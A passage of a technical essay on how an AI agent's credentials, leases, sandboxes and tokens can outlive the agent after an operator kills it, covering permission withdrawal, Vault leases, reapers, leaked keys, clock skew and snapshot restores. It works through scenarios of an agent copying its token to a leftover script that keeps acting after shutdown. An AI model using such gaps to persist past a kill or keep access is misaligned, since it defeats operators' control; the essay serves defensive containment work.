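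Programs can also exchange tokens like these for cloud credentials, which may stay valid after the pod or job ends. Google gives the new token the same expiry time as the original token, though nobody can revoke it before then. AWS starts a new session, which lasts one hour by default. If a GitHub job gets AWS credentials at 13:50 and ends at 14:02, GitHub's token expires with the job, but the AWS credentials last until 14:50.

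### Permissions that end with a subgoal

A permission that lasts for a whole job can still last too long if the agent needs it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a program that withdraws a coding agent's permissions as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that required them.

Portico sits between the model and its tools. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it reaches a part of the task that involves a second file, it requests access. Portico checks the request against rules written before the task began, then issues a handle, a reference that allows certain actions on that file. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the tools the model can see and blocks further use of it. The model can't keep the permission by reporting that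 it is still working on that part, because Portico acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test that it ran itself.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, Portico refused in all 10 and the other version allowed it in all 10. In six scripted attempts to write to a file with an old handle, Portico blocked every write and the other version allowed every one. Six more cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, had the same results. These included network requests and changes to version-control data.

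These perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the comparison version had no way to refuse an old handle. They show that Portico works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work.

Agents finished fewer tasks under Portico. In one set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 of 185 under a fixed list of allowed tools and files. Part of that gap came from permissions that were too narrow from the start. In a further test on real code repositories, agents completed 31 of 42 cases with Portico and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Permissions that end with a subgoal depend on a good rule for deciding when the subgoal is over, and some cases failed because a permission ended too early and the agent had no approved way to get it back, or didn't ask.

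After a hard kill, the agent will never make its tests pass, so passing tests can't end the permission. Something else has to report that the run is over, or an operator has to revoke the permission. A time limit would end the permission if neither happened.

Portico also controls only the requests that pass through it. Its handles don't work with other services, so a script elsewhere can't do much with a copied handle. But if one of the agent's tools has a cloud token, withdrawing a handle doesn't make the token expire sooner. A script with a copy of the token could still contact the cloud service directly.

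### What a copied token can do

A token's scope limits what a leftover copy can be used for until it expires. A copy with forty minutes left is more dangerous if it permits deleting machines across a whole account than if it permits only reading one folder.

Google lets developers use an existing token to make a narrower one that works only on certain files in its storage service. The new token expires when the original does, so narrowing a token doesn't extend its life. An agent's harness could keep the broader token and give each tool only a narrow one.

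Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for checking permission at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. A service the script can't bypass, such as the storage service, has to enforce the check, because a leftover script with a copy of the token can skip a check that happens only in the agent's harness.

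Most cloud tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A key-bound token also requires proof that the sender has a particular private key. Google offers key-bound tokens for its agent identities, which are accounts meant for AI agents. The agent can request a token bound to its certificate, and the token then works only over a connection where the agent has proved it has the certificate's private key. These tokens last an hour by default, or less if the certificate is about to expire.

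Someone who copies only the token can't use it, but they can if they also copy the key or run a program on the same machine that is allowed to use the key. A key held only in the agent's memory is lost after a hard kill, but one saved to disk remains until somebody removes it.

In the running example, the agent received its one-hour token at 13:40. Suppose that at 13:50 it copied the token to a script in its sandbox, and that the operator killed the agent at 14:00 as before. The script doesn't stop. It tries to read a file at 14:10, delete one at 14:20 and read another at 14:41. Whether it succeeds depends on the token:

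| Type of token | Read at 14:10 | Delete at 14:20 | Read at 14:41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token with full access to storage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bearer token that can only read | Yes | No | No |
| Key-bound token, with the key only on the agent's machine | No | No | No |

The copy had the same expiry time as the original, so passing it on at 13:50 didn't give the script an extra ten minutes. The kill at 14:00 didn't affect any of the three requests. Before 14:40, the script could have used a bearer token to read every file it was allowed to read.

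If this had been an Azure managed-identity token with 24 hours left, the copy would have worked until about 13:40 the next day.

### What agent protocols require

Agents increasingly use shared protocols to reach tools and other agents. These protocols mostly let the token's issuer set its lifetime, though they could require short-lived tokens everywhere.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three protocols for communication between agents. Google introduced one of them, Agent2Agent (A2A), so that agents from different companies could give each other tasks. The paper reported, based on earlier literature rather than its own tests, that A2A didn't enforce token expiry and that some tokens lasted for hours. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) recommended short-lived tokens but left enforcement optional. CORAL, which combines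 messages between agents with payments on a blockchain, had a default token lifetime of 24 hours.

Louck and colleagues also found that a single A2A token could cover unrelated services, so a token passed on for one task might allow several others. ACP did better because it tied tokens to particular operations, although several items sent in one request could share the same permissions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to connect models to tools and data, has rules on tokens for servers reached over the web. Under its June 2025 specification, issuers should use short-lived access tokens, and servers must reject expired ones. The specification doesn't define "short-lived" in minutes. The authorisation rules are optional, and they don't apply when the tool server runs on the same computer as the agent, which is common. Such a server usually takes its credentials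 from its local settings, where a developer may well have put an API key with no expiry date.

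## Expiring API keys and resources that must be removed

A cloud token expires because the service that receives it checks the token's expiry time against a clock. Many other things an agent holds have no built-in expiry time. A typical API key is a random string that works until the provider removes it from a list, and a rented machine runs until something switches it off. To make these expire, a separate program called a reaper finds whatever has passed its end time and removes it.

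A hard kill of the agent doesn't stop the reaper, but the reaper can fail for the same reasons as the agent's own cleanup code. It may not be running, its list of resources to delete may be incomplete, or the service may reject the deletion. The risk is small in etcd, because the servers that time a lease also store the keys attached to it. It is larger when the reaper has to delete something on a system it doesn't control.

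### A database account with a lease

HashiCorp's Vault program stores secrets and creates new ones, called dynamic secrets, on request. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, every dynamic secret has a lease, and Vault revokes the secret when the lease ends.

Suppose an agent has to read a PostgreSQL database. The operator has already given Vault a privileged account there and a template of commands. With the settings shown in HashiCorp's *PostgreSQL database secrets engine*, the process runs like this:

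1. The agent's harness presents its own Vault token and asks for database credentials.
2. Vault makes up a username and password, creates a database account with them, and lets the account read the tables.
3. Vault records a one-hour lease and sends the harness the username, the password and the lease's ID.
4. The harness renews the lease for as long as it needs the account, up to 24 hours in total.
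5. When the lease ends, Vault connects to the database again and deletes the account.

Each request produces a different account, so an operator can remove a dead agent's account without disturbing other agents.

The template in this example also gives the password an end date, which PostgreSQL itself checks. HashiCorp's *Dynamic Secrets*, an older tutorial, notes that this date takes effect even if Vault is offline or can't reach the database. The account therefore has both kinds of expiry, a date that the verifier checks and a reaper that deletes the account.

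Setting an expiry date for a PostgreSQL role does less than deleting the role would. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE ROLE*, the date applies only to the role's password, so it doesn't stop anyone who logs in by another method. PostgreSQL also checks the password only at login, so a connection that a script opened before the date can stay open after it.

Suppose the agent in the running example got such an account at 13:30. The operator killed the agent at 14:00, and the lease ends at 14:30. What happens then depends on which systems are working:

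| Situation at 14:30 | New logins with the password | The account itself |
|---|---|---|
| Vault and the database are both working | Refused | Vault deletes it |
| Vault is offline | Refused | Stays at least until Vault is back |
| Vault can't reach the database | Refused | May stay until an operator deletes it |
| Vault can't reach the database, and the password has no end date | Accepted | May stay until an operator deletes it |

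The last row is the dangerous one, since a leftover script may still have a working connection to the database when Vault doesn't.

The one-hour limit also gives little protection if the harness's own Vault token lasts much longer. In HashiCorp's older tutorial, the application's token lasts 768 hours, or 32 days. A script with a copy of that token could keep requesting new database accounts for up to a month after the agent dies. An operator can stop this by revoking the token, which also makes Vault revoke every lease created with it.

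### When the deletion fails

In an exercise in HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases*, the reader creates a database account with a short lease and then stops the database server. When the lease ends, Vault can't connect, so it logs an error and tries again. The delays between attempts grow, according to HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager*. After the sixth failure, which comes within several minutes, Vault marks the lease "irrevocable" and stops trying.

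The word "irrevocable" is misleading, because it means only that Vault has stopped retrying. An operator can still delete the account once the database is back. A half-hour outage could easily outlast all six attempts, and any account whose lease ended early in the outage would remain in the database.

HashiCorp introduced the limit in version 1.8. Earlier versions retried indefinitely, and tens of thousands of failed leases could slow Vault down, particularly at startup.

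A deletion can also fail while the database is running. MySQL won't delete an account while a view, trigger, stored procedure or scheduled event names it as the definer, the account that object runs under. HashiCorp's *Vault Dynamic MySQL User Revocation Failure* says that no Vault setting gets around this, so a database administrator has to assign those objects to another account first. PostgreSQL has a similar rule. AWS explains that in its hosted version, nobody can delete an account that owns tables until the tables have a new owner.

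An agent that only reads data won't run into either rule. A coding agent that builds tables or sets up scheduled jobs easily could, so the accounts of the agents that changed the most are the hardest to remove. Scheduled events also remain after the agent dies. MySQL runs them at their set times without any connection from the agent, and they can keep changing data as long as their account has the necessary permissions.

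Sometimes the deletion command is wrong. HashiCorp's *Vault Database Secret Engine Leaving Expired Credentials Utilizing a Custom revocation statement* deals with accounts that pile up in a database after their leases have ended. If the operator doesn't supply a deletion command, Vault uses a generic one. The generic MySQL command specifies an account that can log in from any address, so it may miss an account restricted to particular addresses. The operator can fix this by writing a command that fits the database, letting a test account expire, and checking whether the database still contains it.

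Checking Vault's records isn't enough to confirm that an account is gone, because an operator can force a revocation, which removes a failed lease from those records regardless of the database's response. In HashiCorp's exercise, the forced command reports success and the count of irrevocable leases drops to zero while the database server is still switched off, so the account must still exist. HashiCorp's */sys/leases* warns that Vault "abdicates responsibility" for cleanup in this case.

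This also happens outside exercises. In *Dynamic database leases not expiring*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, an operator found about 12 database users that had outlived their leases. Forced removal cleared the leases from Vault but left the users in the database. According to HashiCorp's *How to list and revoke Vault irrevocable leases by Vault lease id*, Vault can also delete such lease records automatically, two days or more after the lease expires.

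A second reaper could catch these cases by comparing the database's accounts with Vault's leases and reporting any account without a lease. The usernames in HashiCorp's examples all start with "v-", which would make Vault's accounts easy to pick out.

### Sandboxes and rented machines

Deleting a machine is usually easier than deleting a database account, because the provider completely controls the machine. The main problem is making sure that something triggers the deletion.

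The least reliable place for the timer is inside the harness, because a hard kill stops both together. A timer inside the rented machine keeps running if a harness elsewhere dies, but it fails if the machine freezes, and a program with administrator rights on that machine can switch it off. A timer in the provider's control system avoids both problems. For example, Google Cloud lets an operator set a maximum running time for a virtual machine and choose whether Google stops or deletes the machine when that time is up.

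The same reasoning applies to other controls on a sandbox. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, which confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave it. The quarantine works from separate hardware, so it doesn't depend on the agent's computer. But it responds to escape attempts, so a leftover script that stays inside its sandbox would still need a time limit to stop it.

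Where a provider has no such limit, the operator can label each machine with an end time and run a reaper that deletes machines past that time. If the reaper runs every 15 minutes, a machine can last up to 15 minutes past its end time, so the sandbox in the running example would be gone by 17:15 instead of 17:00. A machine that the agent created without a label is a larger danger, because the reaper would never find it. The operator can prevent this by having the provider refuse requests to create unlabelled machines.

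A limit can count total time or idle time. The sandbox in the example has a four-hour limit on total time, so it ends at 17:00 whether or not anything is running. With a 30-minute idle limit instead, the sandbox would end at about 14:30 if the kill left it empty, but a leftover script that did some work every minute could keep it open indefinitely. It makes sense to set both, so that the idle limit ends unused sandboxes early and the total limit ends any that stay active.

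The operator also needs to know what the service counts as activity. If it counts only incoming requests, it may shut down a sandbox in the middle of a long test run. If it counts any processor use, a trivial background program may keep the sandbox running.

Stopping a machine ends its programs and most of the cost. The disk and any keys saved on it remain, and the provider keeps charging for the storage. Anyone with permission can restart the machine, and any script set to run at startup would then run again.

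Deletion goes further but may still leave resources behind. When someone terminates a machine, AWS by default deletes the disk it started from but keeps any disks attached later. A reserved internet address also stays in the account, and AWS charges for it until somebody releases it. A reaper that deletes only machines therefore needs to look for leftover disks and addresses separately.

The cost of a missing time limit depends mostly on the machine. Suppose an agent rents one for $30 an hour and dies at 14:00 on a Friday. If nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, the machine runs for another 67 hours and costs $2,010. If the machine had a fixed time limit with three hours left, it would cost another $90.

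### API keys and what can replace them

An API key can expire as a token does if the provider stores an end date with it and checks that date at each request. The large cloud providers differ in whether their keys have an end date. Microsoft's application secrets have one, though it may be a year or more away. Google's service-account keys have none by default, but an organisation can require one for new keys. AWS's long-term access keys have no end date at all, so they work until someone deactivates or deletes them.

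Vault can put a lease on an AWS key by creating the key when an agent asks for it and deleting it when the lease ends. As with the MySQL accounts, expiry depends entirely on the reaper. If Vault fails to delete the key, the key keeps working because AWS has no expiry date to check.

This works only if the provider lets a program create and delete keys. Otherwise an operator may save an existing key in Vault's key-value store. That store doesn't issue leases, but it sometimes returns a lease duration, which could mislead a developer because the key still works at the provider after that time has passed.

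With workload identity, a program doesn't need a stored key. GitHub jobs and Kubernetes pods already work this way, exchanging their own tokens for short-lived cloud credentials. Blycha and colleagues list several efforts to extend the approach to agents, including SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs such identities across platforms, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID.

With short-lived credentials, a dead agent leaves no permanent key to find and delete. But the rule that lets the agent's identity obtain credentials stays in place, so the operator has to remove that rule or stop any leftover program that could still use it.

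The service the agent calls must also accept workload identity. If it accepts only a fixed key, the next best option is to keep the key away from the agent, as Anthropic does by storing tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. A program outside the sandbox can add the key to each permitted request, so a leftover script never has a copy to use elsewhere. The operator can then cut off the script's access by closing its route to that program, even though the key never expires.

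### Leaked keys that still work

People rarely revoke old keys, even when the keys are in public view. The best evidence comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, an annual report on credentials left in code and other places where they don't belong. GitGuardian scans public commits, the sets of changes that developers publish on GitHub. It counted 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*. The 2024 count was 23.8 million.

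GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. At that rate of decline, half of the remaining secrets would still work after roughly another eight years.

Later leaks show a similar pattern. GitGuardian reports that 66% of the secrets found in 2023 were still valid, compared with 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. About a quarter of the newest group had already stopped working, while only a little over a third of the oldest group had stopped working in about four years. Owners who revoke a leaked key seem to do so mostly early, and a key that survives the first year will probably survive the next.

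GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing leaked secrets, so it has an interest in alarming numbers, but the retest is a fairly simple measurement because a provider either accepts a key or doesn't. Its main limitation is that the percentages exclude secrets that nobody could initially confirm as valid. About 46% of the secrets that GitGuardian rates as critical have no vendor-supplied check, according to its press release. A working key may also not give access to anything important.

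These are leaked keys, and nobody has made a similar count of keys left behind by dead agents. There is little reason to expect better results for those, since a scanner that searches public code can't find a key on the disk of a stopped machine.

According to GitGuardian, teams don't replace keys because they fear breaking something in production. That fear is reasonable when nobody knows which programs use a key. Setting an expiration date when a key is created makes the owner build a way to replace it before many programs depend on it. But if the owner forgets to replace the key, healthy programs stop working on that date.

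### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. OAuth is a standard way to let one service use data in another without a password. The tokens belonged to Drift, a Salesloft product that powers an AI chatbot on many corporate websites (Krebs on Security, 2025). Drift held them because customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

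The intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and refresh tokens. A refresh token is a longer-lasting credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, so revoking only the access tokens would have left a way to get more. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security observed, didn't mention the theft.

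The revocation also missed some of the intruders' tokens. They had used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens too. An expiry date on each token would have applied to both products without anyone having to identify the intruders' tokens.

The stolen data contained other credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruders searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these credentials. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched the text of its stolen support cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers can paste into a case. It replaced all 104 and found no sign that anyone had misused them. But the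 intruders had taken the text on 17 August, and Cloudflare didn't learn of the breach until 23 August, so any tokens that still worked stayed usable for at least six days.

Cloudflare then gave its connected services new secrets and began replacing them every week. According to its timeline, the intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records at 22:14 on 12 August and finished copying them at about 11:15 on 17 August, some 109 hours later. If Cloudflare had already been replacing secrets weekly, and the intruder had arrived at a random point in the cycle, there would have been about a 65% chance of a replacement during that period. The replacement would have locked the intruder out unless they could steal the new secret as well. But the intruder spent most of that time looking around. The final copying took just over three minutes, so an intruder who already knew what to take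 could have finished well within the life of a one-hour token.

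## Clocks and the moment of expiry

An expiring right ends when some clock reaches a set time, so a clock error can change the residual window. Clock skew is the difference between what two clocks show at one moment, and clock drift is the difference in how fast they run. Uncorrected drift builds up into skew. A clock that runs 50 parts per million fast gains 3 milliseconds in a minute, but more than two minutes in a month.

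The kind of clock error that matters depends on how the issuer states the time limit. A lock lease usually lasts for a set duration, such as 60 seconds. The issuer and the holder each time it separately, so their clocks can show different times as long as they run at the same rate. A cloud token instead carries the date and time it expires, so any difference between the issuer's and verifier's clocks makes the token last longer or shorter than intended.

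A lease is safe only if the holder treats it as expired before the issuer does. Panas (2026) notes in *Ditto*, a paper on reading from replicated databases, that this requires a known limit on either clock skew or clock drift.

### How much of a lease the holder can use

A holder always gets slightly less than the term that the issuer grants. Gray and Cheriton calculated the usable term for their file server:

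t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term at the server and t_c is the part the holder can use. The message granting the lease takes m_prop to travel. Each computer needs m_proc to handle it, which counts twice because one sends the message and the other receives it. The allowance for uncertainty in the clocks is ε. The maximum keeps the result from going below zero.

Suppose the term is 10 seconds, the message takes 50 milliseconds to travel, each computer needs 5 milliseconds to process it, and the clock allowance is 100 milliseconds. The holder can then use the lease for 9.84 seconds. With a term of 0.1 seconds, it couldn't use the lease at all. Gray and Cheriton point out that such a lease is worse than none, because other users still have to wait for it to end.

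Clock errors in one direction are dangerous, while errors in the other direction mostly waste time:

| Clock error | If the holder is alive | If the holder is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's clock runs fast | The issuer may give the lock away while the holder is still using it | The lock comes free early |
| Issuer's clock runs slow | No conflict | The lock comes free late |
| Holder's clock runs slow | The holder may keep using a lock it has lost | No effect |
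| Holder's clock runs fast | The holder renews or stops too early | No effect |

A dead agent's clock doesn't affect how long its lock lasts. The safety margins below are for agents that are still running but have lost contact with the issuer, which can't distinguish them from dead ones.

### When the holder must stop

A holder can work out a safe stopping time without knowing how long messages take. Suppose both clocks run within a fraction *r* of true speed and the lease has term *T*.

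1. The holder starts its timer and then sends its request.
2. The issuer receives the request, starts its own timer for *T* and replies. Its timer therefore starts after the holder's.
3. If the issuer's clock runs as fast as possible, its timer finishes after *T*/(1 + *r*) seconds of true time.
4. If the holder's clock runs as slowly as possible, it shows only (1 − *r*) times that amount at that moment.

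The holder must therefore stop when its own timer shows:

*T*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

For a 60-second lease and an *r* of 0.0002 (200 parts per million), this is about 59.976 seconds, so the margin shortens the holder's time by only 24 milliseconds.

Starting the timer before sending the request is more important than the margin. If the holder started the timer only when the reply arrived, and the reply took two seconds to arrive, the holder could use the lock for almost two seconds too long.

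Burns, Rees and Long (2000), in *Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage*, add the safety margin to the issuer's wait. In their system, computers read and write shared disks directly, so a computer that has lost contact with the lock server can still change files. Each computer counts the full term from the moment it sends a message that the server later acknowledges. Before reassigning a lock, the server waits for the term multiplied by (1 + ε), where ε limits the difference in speed between the two clocks. Burns and colleagues prove that the old holder's lease has ended by then.

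Their server doesn't time leases during normal operation. It starts a timer only when a computer fails to answer a message, and from then on it must not acknowledge anything from that computer, since an acknowledgement would renew the lease. A dead computer's lock can therefore stay in place for hours if the server has no reason to contact that computer. Once the server does try and decides that the computer has failed, it has to wait only slightly more than one lease term. *Bodega* (2025), another design for replicated databases, divides the margin, so the holder stops a little early and the issuer waits a little longer.

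*Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?*, a blog post by a MongoDB researcher on emptysqua.re, gives figures that help in choosing *r*. The quartz oscillators in servers usually drift by at most 50 parts per million. Clock synchronisation programs add to this when they slew the clock, which means correcting an error gradually by speeding the clock up or slowing it down. The post gives maximum slewing rates for two common programs, 500 parts per million for ntpd and 1,000 for chrony.

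Adding the oscillator's 50 parts per million to chrony's 1,000 gives an *r* of 0.00105. The holder of a 60-second lease would then have to stop at about 59.87 seconds, which is still a small loss. Chrony's limit is configurable, so an operator should check the setting before relying on this figure. The post argues that a badly misconfigured timer is more likely to cause trouble than a margin that is slightly too small.

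### What Chubby and Kubernetes assume

For Chubby, Burrows requires that the server's clock run faster than the client's by no more than a known constant factor. This limit on drift rules out the dangerous combination of a fast server clock and a slow client clock. A slow server clock would only make a dead client's session last longer.

Kubernetes leader election uses a much larger margin. By default, the program that holds the lease gives up if it can't renew for 10 seconds, and a rival takes over after seeing no renewal for 15 seconds. According to Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), the ratio of these two settings is roughly the difference in clock speed the method can tolerate, so the defaults allow one clock to run about 1.5 times as fast as another. For a factor of two, *leaderelection* suggests raising the settings to 30 and 60 seconds.

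No ordinary server clock runs 50% fast, so most of that five-second gap can absorb network delays and short pauses. Even so, the Kubernetes project warns that the method doesn't guarantee a single active leader.

The method tolerates any amount of clock skew because a rival watches for the lease record to change and times the interval on its own clock, ignoring the time written in the record. A rival that has just started must therefore wait the full 15 seconds, even if the previous holder died an hour ago.

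### Clocks inside replicated databases

A service that grants leases may depend on a lease itself. If the leader of a service such as etcd loses contact with the other servers, they may elect a new one while the old leader still answers requests. An agent that contacts the old leader could get an out-of-date answer about who holds a lock. The leader can avoid this by checking with a majority of the servers before each answer, but this is slow. A leader lease lets it answer without this check for a limited time.

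Davis, Demirbas and Deng (2025) report in *LeaseGuard* that many systems implement leases incorrectly. They cite lease bugs in HashiCorp's and etcd's versions of Raft, a widely used method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Users reported the HashiCorp bugs in 2016 and the etcd bug, a miscalculated lease timeout, in 2024. All were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote the paper. Leader changes are also common at scale. In MongoDB's public cloud service, about half of the roughly 200,000 groups of servers hold a leader election in any given week.

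LeaseGuard uses clocks that return a range of times containing the true time. The leader stamps each entry in its log with such a range. To allow for uncertainty in both the leader's clock and its own, another server treats the entry as expired only if the latest time it could have been written, plus the lease's term, is earlier than the earliest time it could be now.

Most of LeaseGuard would also work with plain timers and a margin for drift, except for a feature that lets a new leader answer some requests under its predecessor's lease. Two successive leaders may have started their timers for that lease at different moments, so one could treat it as current after the other had treated it as expired. A timestamp in the log gives both leaders the same starting point.

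In a test on AWS, where the average clock error was under 50 microseconds, a new leader answered 9,930 of 10,000 read requests during the half-second before the old lease ended. But if the true time falls outside the range a clock returns, two leaders may act on leases at the same time, and the old leader may return stale data.

Bad clocks do less harm when a system uses them only to run faster. The database protocol in *Tiga* (2025) became much slower when its developers simulated an unstable time service. Better clocks can make a database faster. *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) reports that YugabyteDB used to allow for up to 500 milliseconds of clock skew. When it used the measured clock error on AWS machines instead, latency improved threefold and throughput doubled in a simulated workload.

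### Tokens and clock leeway

The verifier needs the correct date to decide when a token expires. Let *a* be how far the issuer's clock is ahead of true time when it creates the token, and *b* how far the verifier's clock is ahead when the token expires. Many verifiers also accept a token for a short time after its end date, to allow for skew. If that leeway is *L*, then:

actual lifetime = *T* + *a* − *b* + *L*

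In the running example, the agent's one-hour token was issued at 13:40. If the issuer's clock is correct, the verifier's clock is two minutes slow and the leeway is one minute, the verifier will accept the token until 14:43, making the residual window 43 minutes instead of 40.

Cloud clocks are usually far more accurate than that. AWS's open-source program *ClockBound* calculates the largest possible error of a clock set over the network from three measurements:

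error bound = |local offset| + root dispersion + (root delay / 2)

The local offset is the correction that the machine's clock still needs. Root dispersion is the drift accumulated along the chain of time servers, and root delay is the network delay along that chain. A sample reading in AWS's *Set the time reference on your EC2 instance* gives an offset of about 2 microseconds, a dispersion of 225 and a delay of 363. Adding the offset, the dispersion and half the delay gives an error bound of about 409 microseconds. In AWS's other samples, the bound is about 91 microseconds for machines in a special group with better time sources, and about 5 for machines that read a hardware clock directly.

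Clocks are less accurate outside a data centre. *Gradient Clock Synchronization with Practically Constant Local Skew* (2025) puts the worst-case error of synchronisation over the internet at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which is still tiny compared with the lifetime of a one-hour token.

Leeway therefore usually adds more time than clock error does. The standard *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) permits "some small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes". Docker's registry, which stores packaged programs, allowed 60 seconds when checking tokens, nearly 150,000 times the error bound in AWS's first sample.

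A minute of leeway adds less than 2% to the lifetime of a one-hour token, but 20% to that of a five-minute one. With five minutes of leeway, a five-minute token lasts ten minutes. An operator who shortens token lifetimes to limit what a dead agent can do should therefore reduce the leeway too.

The standard also makes the expiry date optional. If a verifier checks the date only when there is one, a token without a date never expires. The verifier should reject such tokens.

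Skew can also lock out a live agent. If the issuer's clock is slightly ahead, a fresh token may appear to have been issued in the future. In *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a developer points out that OpenID Connect, a login standard that uses these tokens, allows leeway for expiry but doesn't say whether to accept a token with a future issue time. The agent's own clock also matters when it signs requests. AWS may reject a signed request if the sender's clock is wrong, according to its *Precision clock and time synchronization on your EC2 instance*.

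A verifier may have no sign that its clock is wrong. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the two main clock synchronisation protocols produce timestamps that don't include their accuracy. A verifier that uses ClockBound gets an error range and a status, so it could refuse requests when its clock is unreliable. Credentials that depend on a regular heartbeat also need reliable clocks.

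### Clocks that jump

The safe stopping rule assumes that clocks run at nearly the right speed. A synchronisation program can break this assumption by stepping a clock, which means setting it directly to a new time.

Suppose an agent's harness records that its lock lease ends at 14:00:50. When the machine's clock reads 14:00:45, the synchronisation program sets it back by 30 seconds. The harness could then keep using the lock for 30 seconds after the issuer has ended the lease. It can avoid this by timing the lease with a monotonic clock, which measures elapsed time and isn't affected when a program resets the machine's clock.

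A verifier compares a token's expiry time with its own clock, so changing the clock can change the result. If the clock moves back from 14:41 to 14:39, a token that expired at 14:40 becomes valid again. A program that can set the verifier's clock can therefore extend any token the verifier checks, so a dead agent's leftover script shouldn't have administrator rights on the verifier's machine.

Monotonic clocks can also go wrong. Zhou (2025) submitted a fix to QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, because the monotonic clock could jump forward after live migration, the transfer of a running virtual machine to another physical computer. A forward jump on the lease holder's machine makes the holder stop early, which is safe. The same jump on the issuer's machine could end a lease while its holder was still working.

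### Suspended machines

On Linux, the standard monotonic clock stops while the machine is suspended. For example, suppose an agent on a developer's laptop renews a 60-second lease on a lock at 13:59:50, and the developer closes the lid at 14:00:00. When the lid opens at 14:20, the agent's timer shows that only 10 seconds have passed. The agent treats the lock as its own for almost another 50 seconds, although the lease ended at 14:00:50 and another agent may have taken the lock.

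Linux has a second clock, CLOCK_BOOTTIME, that also counts suspended time. A harness that uses it can detect on waking that the lease has ended. This protects the lock only if the harness checks the lease before it acts. If the suspension falls between the check and a write, the write can still arrive late, and the receiving service needs a fencing number to reject it.

Pauses in the cloud are often less of a problem. The emptysqua.re post explains that the main providers base a virtual machine's clock on the host computer's clock, so it stays correct after a pause. Other systems may lose some time. According to Broadcom's *Migrating virtual machine may cause guest operating system clock to fall behind*, VMware's software steps a lagging clock forward when the machine resumes, but by default only if the lag is more than one second. A lag of 0.8 seconds would therefore remain, and if an agent's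 timer also missed that time, the error would be more than 30 times the 24-millisecond margin in the stopping rule.

### Agents restored from a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine and can include the contents of the machine's memory. Restoring a snapshot can bring back an agent that an operator has killed, along with its record of the leases and credentials it held.

Suppose the provider takes a snapshot of the agent's machine at 13:59:55, the operator kills the agent at 14:00:00, and somebody restores the snapshot at 14:30:

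| What the agent holds | What its restored memory indicates | Actual position at 14:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock lease, renewed at 13:59:50 | About 55 seconds left | Ended at 14:00:50 |
| Cloud token, issued at 13:40 | About 40 minutes left | 10 minutes left |
| API key | Valid until midnight | Valid until midnight |

The lock is dangerous because the restored agent may act on a lease that ended half an hour earlier. The token still expires at 14:40, because the verifier uses its own clock. But both the token and the key still work at 14:30, so the restored agent can resume its work. An operator who wants the agent to stay dead should delete its snapshots or revoke its credentials before anyone can restore it.

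The restored program needs a signal that it has come from a snapshot. UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock* specifies two values that the host can share with a virtual machine. The generation count changes when somebody restores or clones the machine, and the disruption marker changes when its clock may have become unreliable, for example after live migration. The generation count doesn't change when the machine pauses and resumes, so a harness still needs a clock that includes the time spent paused.

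After a restore, a machine's old clock calibration no longer matches real time. Woodhouse (2025), who reviewed the addition of the generation count to Linux, objected to describing this as a jump forward in time, because clocks normally move forward. Woodhouse also suggested saying that a restored machine may need to discard unique identifiers and reset its network connections.

When the generation count changes, an agent's harness should treat all the agent's leases as lost and request new ones from the issuer before doing anything else. Correcting the clock isn't enough, because a clone can have an accurate clock and the same lease ID as the original. If both copies are running, both may renew the lease and use the same lock.

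When the disruption marker changes, the first step is to correct the clock. The ClockBound daemon, a background program, tells chrony to synchronise the clock again and reports the clock's status to other programs in the meantime. A verifier needs this protection as much as an agent does. If a storage service is restored at 15:00 with its clock showing 14:10, it will again accept a dead agent's token that expired at 14:40. The service should refuse all requests that depend on an expiry date until its clock is correct.

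## Requests that arrive after the lease has ended

Even with accurate clocks, a request that an agent sends before its lease ends can arrive afterward. When a lock lease lapses, the lock service updates its record and can give the lock to another agent. The storage service that holds the locked file usually has no access to that record, so it carries out a late write like any other.

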